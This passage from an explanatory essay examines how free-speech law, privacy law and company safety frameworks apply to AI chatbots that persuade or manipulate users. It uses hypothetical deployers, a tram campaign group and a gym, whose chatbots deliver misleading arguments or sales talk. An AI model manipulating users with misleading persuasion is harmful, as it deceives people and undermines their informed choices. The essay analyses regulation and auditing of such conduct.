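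Groups that favour protection include FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, and TechFreedom, a technology think tank. Their most useful precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the rights of the recipients, not on whether the foreign senders had any. A voter could likewise have a right to receive an argument for the tram, even if no person wrote it. Without such a right, a government could perhaps order chatbots not to criticise it.

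The law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He reasons that speech needs a speaker, and that a model's output doesn't communicate anything on behalf of its developer, who can't predict what the output will be. His argument is most convincing for a lean that nobody chose, and much less so for the tram group, whose members decided on a message and wrote instructions for delivering it, rather like a campaign that hires canvassers. So the most deliberate political persuasion probably has the strongest claim to protection.

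If the tram chatbot's output were protected speech, a ban on its misleading arguments would be very hard to defend in court, because even deliberate lies have some protection under *Alvarez*. A ban on misleading sales talk would be easier to defend, since American courts don't protect misleading commercial speech. The gym could therefore lose even if a court agreed that its chatbot's output was speech. If chatbot output were not speech at all, legislators could ban much more, including arguments that users wanted to hear.

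Requiring a company to disclose information about its chatbot could violate the company's free-speech rights even if the chatbot's output had no protection, because the notice is the company's own statement. Courts usually allow the government to require short factual notices in advertising, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld rules that made political advertisers identify themselves. The government could probably make the tram group name itself as sponsor. An order to publish the group's whole system prompt would be easier to challenge, because the prompt might reveal its campaign strategy. Listeners' rights are a weak objection to either rule, since voters would still receive every argument and would know more about where it came from.

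Whether a mandatory audit would survive a legal challenge depends on what the company has to report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI provider could raise the same objection if it had to report how many of its answers were manipulative. Requiring the provider to let an outsider run tests would avoid that objection, but it could still raise others.

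### Privacy law and the logs

Auditing real conversations requires logs, which privacy law often favours deleting. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies may keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Data that reveal someone's health or political opinions have extra protection, and chats often contain both. A provider can keep some conversations to investigate abuse, but storing all of them in case an auditor wants them would be hard to justify.

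The European Commission expects providers to act when they learn that a deployer is using their model for banned manipulation. It also warns that checks for misuse should not become general monitoring. A provider could investigate the gym after complaints or suspicious results, but reading every deployer's conversations just in case would be harder to defend.

American courts can force a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A similar order could preserve evidence of manipulation, but only after someone suspected it and sued. It would also affect millions of people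 who had nothing to do with the dispute.

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, may limit the government's access to chat logs. American courts have traditionally given people less protection for information they hand to a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though the phone company held them. Chat logs can reveal at least as much about someone's life, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

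Companies also have rights over their records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a request before complying. A law that gave officials instant access to chat logs would invite the same objection. A law would be easier to defend if it instead required reports containing only totals, or tests that don't involve real users.

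### What companies have promised

AI companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests for severe risks before releasing a model. The first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion among four tracked categories, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

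OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, pointing to its published rules for model behavior, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. These measures are weaker for private sessions. The tram group would already be breaking the ban, but OpenAI would have to notice the violation, and its investigations have relied partly on public posts.

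The risk has partly returned through European rules. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess for their most advanced models. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so ignoring this requirement would have legal consequences.

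In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Unlike Article 5, this threshold doesn't require significant harm to each person, so it could cover modest harm to a great many people. But Google DeepMind runs the tests and judges what counts as severe, and it could drop the category, as OpenAI did.
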